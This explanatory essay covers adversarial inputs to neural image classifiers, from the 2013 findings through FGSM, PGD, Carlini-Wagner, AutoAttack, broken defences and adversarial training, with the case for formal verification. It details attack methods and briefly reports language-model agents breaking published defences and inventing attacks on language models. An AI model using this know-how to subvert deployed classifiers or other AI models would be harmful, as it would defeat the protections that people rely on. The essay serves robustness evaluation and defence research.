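# Adversarial Inputs and the Case for Verifying Neural Network Classifiers over Input Regions

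## What is an adversarial input, and what does it reveal about a classifier?

An adversarial input, often called an adversarial example in the literature, is a correctly classified input that someone has changed slightly so that a neural network gives it the wrong label. In image recognition, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers described the effect in deep networks in 2013, and many have since built attacks, which are programs that search for adversarial inputs, and defences against them. Others work on verification, which means trying to prove that no adversarial input exists within a stated distance of a given image. Whether such proofs are worth pursuing depends on what adversarial inputs are and why networks have them.

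### Classifiers, margins and distances

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, one for each pixel, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so a classifier for it turns 784 numbers between 0 and 1 into ten scores.

A neural network computes the scores in layers. A typical layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result. The most common is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce a loss, a number that grows when the network favours wrong classes on the training images. Since a ReLU consists of two straight pieces, a network of ReLU layers is piecewise linear. The input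 space divides into many regions, and inside each region the scores are a linear function of the pixels plus a constant.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If an image of a 3 gets 4.1 for "3" and 3.1 for the runner-up "8", the margin is 1. The label is correct as long as the margin is positive, so an attacker must reduce the margin to zero or below to get a wrong label.

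The perturbation is the change added to the image, and a norm measures its size. Three norms are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the L1 norm is the sum of all the changes (ignoring signs), and the L2 norm is straight-line length. A perturbation that changes each of the 784 pixels by 0.1 has an L∞ norm of 0.1, an L2 norm of 2.8 and an L1 norm of 78.4. Turning a single black pixel white has size 1 under all three norms, so it is the larger perturbation under L∞ but the smaller one under L1 and L2.

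The ε-ball of an image x contains all inputs within distance ε of x. Under the L∞ norm, this ball is a box in which each pixel can change independently by up to ε. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, in which an input x′ in the ε-ball is adversarial if the classifier labels it differently from x but a person would still classify it correctly. Measuring distance with a norm cannot verify the second condition, though a small ε makes it very likely. The robustness radius of x is the distance from x to its nearest adversarial input.

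### The 2013 experiments

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that the network gives x + r the label l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for label l, and tuned the weight until the network gave x + r the label l. A network's loss has many local minima, so the search can return a perturbation that isn't the shortest.

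They ran it on linear classifiers and small networks for MNIST, on AlexNet (a convolutional network for the ImageNet photo collection), and on a network of about a billion parameters trained on about 10 million YouTube images. For every image they tried, they found an adversarial input that was hard to tell from the original by eye. AlexNet labelled several of the altered photographs "ostrich".

Small adversarial changes can cause more errors than much stronger random noise. Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. On MNIST, an average adversarial distortion of about 0.06 reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times stronger, left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than most of the adversarial distortions, caused no errors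 in two of their networks.

The adversarial inputs also transferred, meaning that an input made for one network could mislead another. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves with no image in common and trained networks on each. Adversarial inputs built for a network from the first half had a weak effect on a network of the same design from the second half, causing 5.9% errors against 2.4% for Gaussian noise of similar size. But when they stretched the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. A network of a different design trained on the first half failed on 98% of the stretched inputs. Stretching helps because a minimal perturbation only just crosses the boundary of the network it was made for, so it can easily fall short of another network's boundary even when it points in the right direction.

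The same direction can also change the labels of many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built a single perturbation that changed a classifier's labels for 85% of ImageNet images. Its L2 norm was about 4% of an average image's. Random vectors of the same length changed 10% of the labels. Another perturbation, computed for one network design, changed the labels of more than half of the images for each of five other designs.

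### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial inputs lie in tiny, extremely improbable pockets, scattered so densely that there is one near almost every image, as the rational numbers are among the reals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a much simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), that even a linear function can have adversarial inputs if it takes enough inputs.

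A two-class linear classifier with margin w·x + b might have 784 weights, each +0.02 or −0.02. If a perturbation can change each pixel by ε = 0.1, the worst case is that every pixel moves in the direction that lowers the margin. Each pixel then lowers it by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, and all 784 together lower it by about 1.57.

If coin flips decide the directions, the contributions mostly cancel. Their total has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.002 × √784, or about 0.06. The worst case is √784, or 28, times that standard deviation.

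If the original margin was 1, the worst perturbation easily flips the label. The coin flips would have to land about 18 standard deviations from their mean to do the same, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of that is below 1 in 10⁶⁹. Random sampling will therefore almost certainly never find the worst perturbation, even though the two perturbations have exactly the same size under all three norms.

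For an image with n pixels and an average weight of size m, changing each pixel by at most ε can shift a linear classifier's output by up to ε·m·n, so the possible shift grows with the number of pixels even when ε stays fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that ordinary digital images store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes below that level, but a linear classifier adds up their effects across all the pixels.

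A linear classifier, unlike a deep network, has an exact formula for its robustness radius. The L2 radius is the margin divided by the L2 norm of the weights, and the L∞ radius is the margin divided by their L1 norm. With the numbers above and a margin of 1, the L∞ radius is 1/15.68, or about 0.064. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this formula as the building block of an attack.

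Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave like this linear example, because designers choose components such as the ReLU for their nearly linear behaviour, which makes training easier. To test this, they replaced w with the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss responds to each pixel, and changed each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a shallow linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the images and a deeper network 89.4%. Linearity would also explain why adversarial inputs transfer between networks. If the direction of the change matters more than the exact point, and if networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, then a direction that causes errors in one network should cause errors in others.

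Experiments have contradicted the strict version of this linear account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an exact method for finding a network's linear pieces along a straight line between two inputs. If the linear account were literally true, an image and its adversarial copy would lie on the same piece. Instead, the line between them crossed many pieces, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The gradients along the line differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average, so the network was not even approximately linear over that distance.

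Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that random noise must be about √d times longer than the worst-case perturbation to change a label, where d is the number of input values. This square-root factor still holds for nonlinear networks if the boundary between two classes is fairly flat near the image, which is a weaker condition than linearity. For ImageNet networks, √d is roughly 400.

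They also studied an attacker who can use only a randomly chosen m-dimensional slice of the input space. The factor then drops to √(d/m), which is only 10 when the attacker controls 1% of the dimensions, so noise that is mostly random and only slightly adversarial can still be dangerous. On four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet, the average measured sizes stayed within 10% of this prediction, down to slices with a hundredth of the dimensions.

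A good test score doesn't rule out adversarial inputs. Test accuracy is the chance that the classifier correctly labels an image drawn at random, and adding random noise to the test images still measures accuracy on random draws. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the label is right at *every* point of the ε-ball, so one misclassified point out of infinitely many is enough for an image to fail. The two figures can be very different. One of the 2013 networks classified 98% of its MNIST test digits correctly, yet Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial inputs for all of them, at an average distortion of 0.062.

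### What theory proves about how common they are

Any classifier that divides a high-dimensional sphere or cube into a few regions of reasonable size leaves most points close to a region other than their own. Daniely (2025) reviews results of this kind in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*. These results assume that points are spread evenly over the space, which photographs are not, so they don't show that classifiers of photographs must be vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

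A second body of theory studies networks with random weights, as they are when training begins. From 2020 on, several groups proved that small adversarial perturbations exist in random fully connected networks, under weaker and weaker conditions. Most image classifiers, however, are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Daniely extended the existence proof to random convolutional networks of constant depth, but did not give a method for finding the perturbation.

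*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) gives a method for finding adversarial inputs and a tighter bound on their distance from the original input. For a fixed input x with d values, most of them not close to zero, a single gradient step reaches an adversarial input with probability at least 0.95. The step's L2 length is of order ‖x‖/√d, so up to a constant factor, the whole perturbation is no larger than the typical size of a single input value, such as one pixel's brightness. No general result could give a much smaller distance, because even a random linear classifier requires a perturbation of this order.

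The proof idea is short. With high probability three things hold:

- The network's output at x is at most some constant a in size.
- The gradient there has length at least C.
- Within distance 2a/C of x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

So the slope stays at least 2C/3 throughout that ball. Moving a distance 2a/C downhill lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign. With two classes, the sign is the label, so the label changes too.

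The theorem covers untrained networks of constant depth, with smooth activation functions and layers that do not widen much. It does not cover the ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work there. The larger limitation is that the networks are untrained, since training could in principle remove the problem.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show that training can produce a non-robust network even when a robust one exists. They consider two-layer ReLU networks and training points that are nearly at right angles to one another, each of length √d, where d is the input dimension. They construct a robust network for such data by giving each training point its own neuron, active only near that point. Changing the label this network assigns to a training point takes a perturbation of length proportional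 to √d. But with about as many training points as dimensions, an idealised form of gradient descent arrives at networks where a perturbation whose length does not depend on d flips the label of every training point.

The perturbation is the same each time, up to sign, and depends only on the training data. This matches the universal perturbations and the transfer between networks seen in experiments. The theorem applies only when the number of training points, or at least the number that attain the smallest margin, is limited, but in Vardi and colleagues' experiments the same perturbation still worked on much larger datasets.

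Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, explain why training prefers the fragile solution when the data fall into clusters. Gradient descent makes each neuron learn an average of the cluster centres instead of a single centre, so a small step against the average works against all of those centres at once. When they trained on labels for the individual clusters, the network provably reached the best possible robustness. Stevinson and colleagues point to crowding inside the network. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must store them in overlapping directions, so a push on one feature also affects others. In small networks built to have this property, the perturbations that an attack found aligned closely with those predicted from the overlaps, and transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the overlaps became more alike. They claim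 only that crowding is sufficient to cause adversarial inputs, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) likewise calls it at least one cause.

These explanations are compatible, and together they suggest that adversarial inputs are a normal result of ordinary training. They do not show that adversarial inputs are inevitable, since robust networks exist in the same settings where training fails to find them. None of the theorems gives the robustness radius of a particular trained network at a particular photograph.

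Szegedy and colleagues had already computed an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers of weights can stretch the difference between two inputs. The limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product, about 790,000, is an upper limit for the whole network. A small product would have guaranteed that no adversarial input lay close to a confidently classified image. This one is too large to guarantee anything useful, but it also does not show that the network ever stretches a difference that much.

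## Why does a failed attack not show that a classifier is robust?

Without a useful guarantee, researchers usually estimate a trained network's robustness by attacking it. They search the ε-ball around each test image for an input that the network mislabels, and report the share of images for which they find none. That share depends on the quality of the search as well as on the network.

### Three ways to search

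Most attacks assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients. The attacker usually tries to maximize the cross-entropy loss without leaving the ε-ball. This loss is L = −log p_y, where y is the correct class and the softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The loss grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability.

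The one-step attack with which Goodfellow and colleagues tested their linear account is called the fast gradient sign method. With ∇L(x) for the gradient of the loss, its formula is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

For a two-class linear classifier the formula is exact, so the step reaches the worst point in the whole ball. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. If the step had failed on an image, that would have proved the classifier robust within the ball around that image. A failed step does not prove this for a deep network, because the slope at x can differ from the slope a short distance away.

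Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it as their main attack, and it became the most popular one. For an L∞ ball it works like this:

1. Pick a random point x₀ in the ε-ball.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that increases the loss.
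3. Clip any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops growing.
5. Restart from another random point, and keep the best result of all the runs.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))), where Π is the clipping.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at points far apart, but the final losses were tightly bunched, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that their experiments could not exclude isolated points with a much higher loss.

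Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for the nearest adversarial input instead of the worst one in a fixed ball. The attacker picks a wrong class t and looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(0, maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′))

The function f is the gap between the highest class score and the score of class t, so it reaches zero when t has the highest score. With a small constant c, the optimiser leaves the image almost unchanged, while a large c gives distance little weight. The attack therefore runs a binary search for the smallest c that produces the label t.

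This is close to the search that Szegedy and colleagues ran in 2013, but with a better f. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f and found that this one was the most effective. It uses the raw scores instead of the probabilities. They also replaced each pixel with ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimised over w. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, the pixel stays between 0 and 1 without clipping, so the attack can use standard optimisers that don't support range limits.

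### What a search can and cannot establish

Local robustness is a claim about every point in a region. One adversarial input refutes it, and anyone can check that input by running the network on it. A failed attack has tested only some of the points, so the rest could still include an adversarial input. As Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) put it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

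Suppose a network mislabels 5 of 100 test images before any attack, and an attack finds adversarial inputs for another 40. Robust accuracy is then at most 55%. It is exactly 55% only if the attack missed no vulnerable images, and each one it missed lowers the true figure by a percentage point. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and running more attacks can lower the bound but never raise it. For the same reason, the distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack finds is an upper bound on the robustness radius.

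A classifier with a single input value shows how a search can miss something quite simple. Let its margin be

1 − 3·ReLU(x − 0.3)

and let the input be x = 0 and the region |x| ≤ 0.7. At 0 the margin is 1, so the label is correct. At x = 0.7 the margin is 1 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2, so the label is wrong and the classifier isn't robust.

The one-step attack does not detect this because the ReLU is off for every x below 0.3, which makes the margin flat around 0 and its gradient there zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack returns the input it began with. PGD started at 0 also returns its starting point, however many steps it takes.

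Random starts help, but they can all fail. A uniform random start lands between 0.3 and 0.7, where following the slope leads to the wrong label, with probability 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. From anywhere else, PGD doesn't move. Ten random starts therefore all fail with probability (1 − 0.286)¹⁰, or about 3.5%. In a test set of 10,000 such images, about 350 would be wrongly counted as robust.

With more inputs, the odds can become far worse. If x in the formula is replaced by the smallest of ten input values, each between −0.7 and 0.7, the margin is flat unless all ten exceed 0.3, which happens for one random start in about 276,000. A ReLU network can compute this minimum exactly. Even with 100,000 restarts, as many as Mądry and colleagues used, every restart would fail about 70% of the time. The final losses would then be identical, because every failed run ends with the margin at 1.

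Flat gradients also occur in real networks, sometimes only because of rounding. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its labels, but softmax then gives the leading class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that almost every gradient entry was zero in one published CIFAR-10 network. An attack on its cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only from 81.30% on unaltered images to 79.67%, while other attacks reduced it to about 40%. Dividing the scores by a constant before computing the loss made PGD much more effective.

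### The record of broken defences

Defensive distillation, an early and prominent defence, failed for nearly this reason. It trains one network with its scores divided by a constant before the softmax, then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's probabilities instead of the original labels. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the method held up against the fast gradient sign attack as well as the attack in its original evaluation.

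The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explained that distillation had succeeded because it makes the inputs to the softmax very large, which causes standard attacks to fail. Carlini and Wagner modified an existing attack to shrink those inputs, made two other minor changes to it, and could then make the classifier give 96.4% of MNIST digits a wrong label of their choice, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

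Two years later, Athalye and colleagues showed that such failures were common. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, leaving out two that came with proofs. Seven of the nine relied on what they named obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defence deprives an attacker of a useful slope. They described three causes and a remedy for each:

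- A defence may clean the image with an operation that has no usable derivative. The attacker runs the operation normally to get the network's output, but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. This works because a cleaned image is close to the original.
- A defence may alter the image at random, so that a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
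- A defence may run a long loop of computations, through which gradients vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables for which the loop has no effect.

These methods reduced four of the seven defences to 0% accuracy and two others to 5% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% on MNIST. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% on CIFAR-10, consistent with the original claim.

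Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a bad attack. One is that random sampling finds adversarial inputs where a gradient attack finds none, as it would in the one-input example above, where about 5% of random points have the wrong label. They cautioned that the signs might not cover every case, but many researchers came to treat the absence of all five as sufficient evidence that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list is not a conclusive test. An attack that shows none of the five signs may still be a bad one.

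By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included a test with an adaptive attack, one designed against that particular defence, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences from leading conferences that they examined, although almost all of these had gone through adaptive testing. For most of them, accuracy fell to the level of an undefended baseline. All but one of the teams behind the defences confirmed that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

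The new attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers and needed no new techniques. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without asking what had changed. Another was to choose a loss that didn't track success, so that even an optimiser guaranteed to find the highest loss in the region could return an input that the classifier labels correctly. The second mistake is worse than the flat gradients above, because more steps or restarts can't fix it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences, and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

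*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) found the same problem in defences for AI agents that work from images of web-shop pages. When the attacker didn't know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attacker knew the defence and used the gradient tricks from 2018, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%, respectively.

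### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein blamed part of this record on attacks that someone has to tune by hand. A careless choice of step size makes an attack weak, and a weak attack makes a defence look strong. Their answer, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune:

- Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε and check progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, they halve the step and continue from the best point so far.
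- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradients.

One PGD version uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a new loss based on the ratio of the margin to the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged, which removes the rounding problem described above. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

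Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without adapting it to any of them. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper reported for all but one network, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8 of those. One MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

The variety of attacks in the set mattered a great deal. On one CIFAR-10 network, the cross-entropy version of PGD left accuracy at 89.48%, while the version with the new loss reduced it to 0%. Another network used an activation function that keeps only the largest values in each layer, so that tiny input changes make the output jump and the gradients are useless. FAB found no adversarial inputs for this network, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, so the network would have looked perfectly robust if its designers had run only FAB. Square Attack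 reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack only as a minimal test for new defences.

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. For each network, the leaderboard gives the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy, meaning the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still described the pair as the standard test.

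In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 networks from the leaderboard. The figures below are averages within each of its four tracks. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Images | Perturbation limit | Networks | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
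| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, where no pixel may change by more than about 3% of its range, has 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. This is a large improvement on Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, which scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, but the best network still fails on about a quarter of the test images under attack.

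### Attacks that AI systems write

AutoAttack does not adapt to each defence. Language-model agents might, which would challenge the conclusion that adaptive attacks need a human. AutoAdvExBench measures how well agents can break defences. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers, together with 24 simplified ones from a self-study course on attacks. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered copies within a set distance of the originals. It succeeds if the defended network's accuracy on the copies is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

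The July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real implementations and 87% of the simplified ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones. Current models would probably do better. A successful attack does not necessarily refute the original paper, because some of the implementations use simplified versions or poorly chosen settings.

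The earlier preprint breaks down where one agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got stuck. The agent had to run the defence on an image, make the computation differentiable, carry out the one-step attack, and extend that to PGD. Of the 51 implementations, 31 passed the first stage, 22 the second, 13 the third and 11 the last. Most failures therefore came before any real search began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, an old programming library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Those 16 failures aren't evidence of robustness, but a table of attack results would look the same if the defences had been robust.

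Agents have since moved from writing known attacks to inventing new ones. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that could read and revise existing attack code devised algorithms that beat more than 30 earlier methods, although the targets were language models, not image classifiers. If this carries over to classifiers, weak defences will fail sooner and published robustness estimates will be more trustworthy. But an agent's failure to find an adversarial input, like a person's, does not show that none exists.

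### How much do stable estimates settle?

Defenders of attack-based testing can fairly say that the worst failures in this record are old and that good estimates no longer fall sharply. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%, and AutoAttack lowered it by only three points. A 2019 network trained with extra unlabelled images scored 59.53% when Croce and Hein tested it in 2020. Its best known accuracy is still 59.53% in a later copy of the leaderboard, on the page *Initial Query* from Carlini's website. For the four networks just above it, the best known accuracy also equals the AutoAttack accuracy.

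This stability is enough for researchers to discard a broken defence within hours and compare two similar ones with some confidence. If AutoAttack misses a few adversarial inputs on each of two similarly trained networks, it slightly overestimates the robust accuracy of both, but the more robust network probably still scores higher.

A failed attack is weaker evidence about the points that no attack has reached than about the points it tried. Three of AutoAttack's four components follow gradients, so they can all miss the same flat region, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries only 5,000 inputs per image. Identical figures in the two columns can also mean that nobody has tried a stronger attack. The networks with stable estimates are mostly products of adversarial training, so their record is little evidence about defences built on a different idea, and those are the defences that past evaluations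 got wrong.

For the leading CIFAR-10 network, 75.28% means that the network mislabels 2,472 of the 10,000 test images, or altered copies of them that someone can produce. Most of the other 7,528 may well be robust, but no attack can establish that for even one of them. A proof can, and one of the 49 networks that Croce and Hein tested, an MNIST network trained to be provable, already had proofs for most of its images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, and the proofs guaranteed at least 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy lies within that 0.64-point range.

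## What does training on adversarial inputs achieve, and what does it leave unknown?

During adversarial training, an attack alters the training images to raise the network's loss, and the network learns to give the altered images their original labels. Few defences have withstood later attacks as well as this one, but the attack used in training can miss adversarial inputs, just as it can in testing.

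### From a pool of examples to a min-max problem

Szegedy and colleagues trained a network on adversarial inputs in 2013, mainly to improve ordinary test accuracy. They kept a pool of adversarial inputs, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training set. The network, which was small and had two hidden layers, reached a test error below 1.2%. A network of the same size had an error of 1.6% with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Accuracy improved only when they also perturbed the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on the results. These error rates are for unaltered digits, so they don't measure robustness.

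Each input in that pool required a slow search. The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new adversarial inputs at every training step. They minimised an equal mix of two losses:

½ L(x) + ½ L(x + ε · sign(∇L(x)))

With training on adversarial inputs, the error on one-step adversarial inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST at ε = 0.25. The error on unaltered digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. A network trained instead on digits with every pixel randomly moved up or down by ε still mislabelled 86.2% of the adversarial inputs, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

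For a two-class linear classifier, the worst perturbation in the ε-ball lowers the margin m by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. Training on that perturbation therefore means minimising log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m)). If this loss is below log 2 for an image, then m is larger than ε‖w‖₁, which proves that no perturbation in the ball can change the label.

Deep networks have no such formula for the worst case. Mądry and colleagues wrote down what training should ideally achieve:

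min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, and E is the average over images x with correct labels y. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the perturbation δ with the highest loss, while the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep that loss low. In practice, they ran PGD from a random start on each training image and then took an ordinary training step on the altered images.

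Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives some support for this procedure. If the loss function is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, the gradient at that maximum shows how to reduce the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds here, since ReLU networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both gaps and relied on experiments, in which the loss on PGD's inputs fell steadily during training.

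Robustness also required larger networks. When they trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image, although the same designs had good accuracy after ordinary training. Their large CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255, labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. The PGD-trained network's accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% under a twenty-step version.

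### Why an approximate maximum is not enough

When a classifier gives the wrong label, it assigns the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the true inner maximum for an image (the highest loss over all inputs in the ball) is below log 2, every input in the ball gets the correct label, and no attack there can succeed.

PGD returns the loss at one point, which is a lower bound on the maximum loss over the allowed region. If the highest loss it finds is 0.1, the maximum could still be 5. Adversarial training reduces this lower bound, either because the network becomes more robust or because it changes so that the attack no longer finds the worst inputs. The training loss looks the same in both cases. A proof of robustness needs an upper bound on the maximum, and some later methods train on such a bound directly. Even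 an exact maximum would cover only the images used in training, so each new image would need its own check.

When a network is trained against a strong attack, much of the improvement in robustness is real. The accuracy under attack reported for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell by only three percentage points when the network was tested with AutoAttack, and verifiers have since proved that adversarial training made a small network more robust. Most or all of the improvement can be illusory if the attack used in training is weaker.

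### Fine-tuning on one attack, measuring with another

Early papers on adversarial training often tested the trained network with the same attack that had generated its training inputs. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) objected that a network could overfit to one attack's inputs and remain just as vulnerable to others. To test this, they needed a measure of robustness that didn't depend on that attack.

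They started from the pointwise robustness ρ of a network f at an image x:

ρ(f, x) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : some input within L∞ distance ε of x gets a different label }

Bastani and colleagues summarised robustness over a test set with two statistics based on the robustness radius, ρ. For a correctly classified image, ρ is the distance to the nearest input that the network labels differently. The adversarial frequency is the share of images with ρ at most ε, and the adversarial severity is the average ρ among those images, so a lower severity is worse. If four images have radii of 4, 12, 30 and 50 and ε is 20, the frequency is 50% and the severity is 8. Bastani and colleagues used ε = 20 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

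To compute ρ exactly, one can write the network as a set of constraints. A linear layer becomes a list of equations. A ReLU with input z and output a becomes a choice: either z ≤ 0 and a = 0, or z ≥ 0 and a = z. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of choices, far too many to try one by one. Bastani and colleagues kept only the combination that holds at x itself, which confines the search to the region around x where the network is linear. There, the nearest adversarial input is the solution to a linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve. It finds an input x′ with the smallest t such that:

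- no pixel of x′ differs from x by more than t;
- every ReLU stays on or off, as it is at x;
- the class with the second-highest score at x scores at least as high as every other class at x′.

Most of the inequalities turn out not to matter, so the program was first solved with the equations alone. Any inequalities the solution violated were then added, and the process was repeated. This reduced the time per MNIST image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

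The program searches one linear region for one wrong label, so its answer is never smaller than the robustness radius ρ and can be much larger. For example, the one-input classifier with margin 1 − 3·ReLU(x − 0.3) has a robustness radius of about 0.63 at x = 0. The ReLU is off at x = 0, so the program searches only inputs up to 0.3. The margin is 1 for all of these inputs, so the program finds no adversarial input at any distance.

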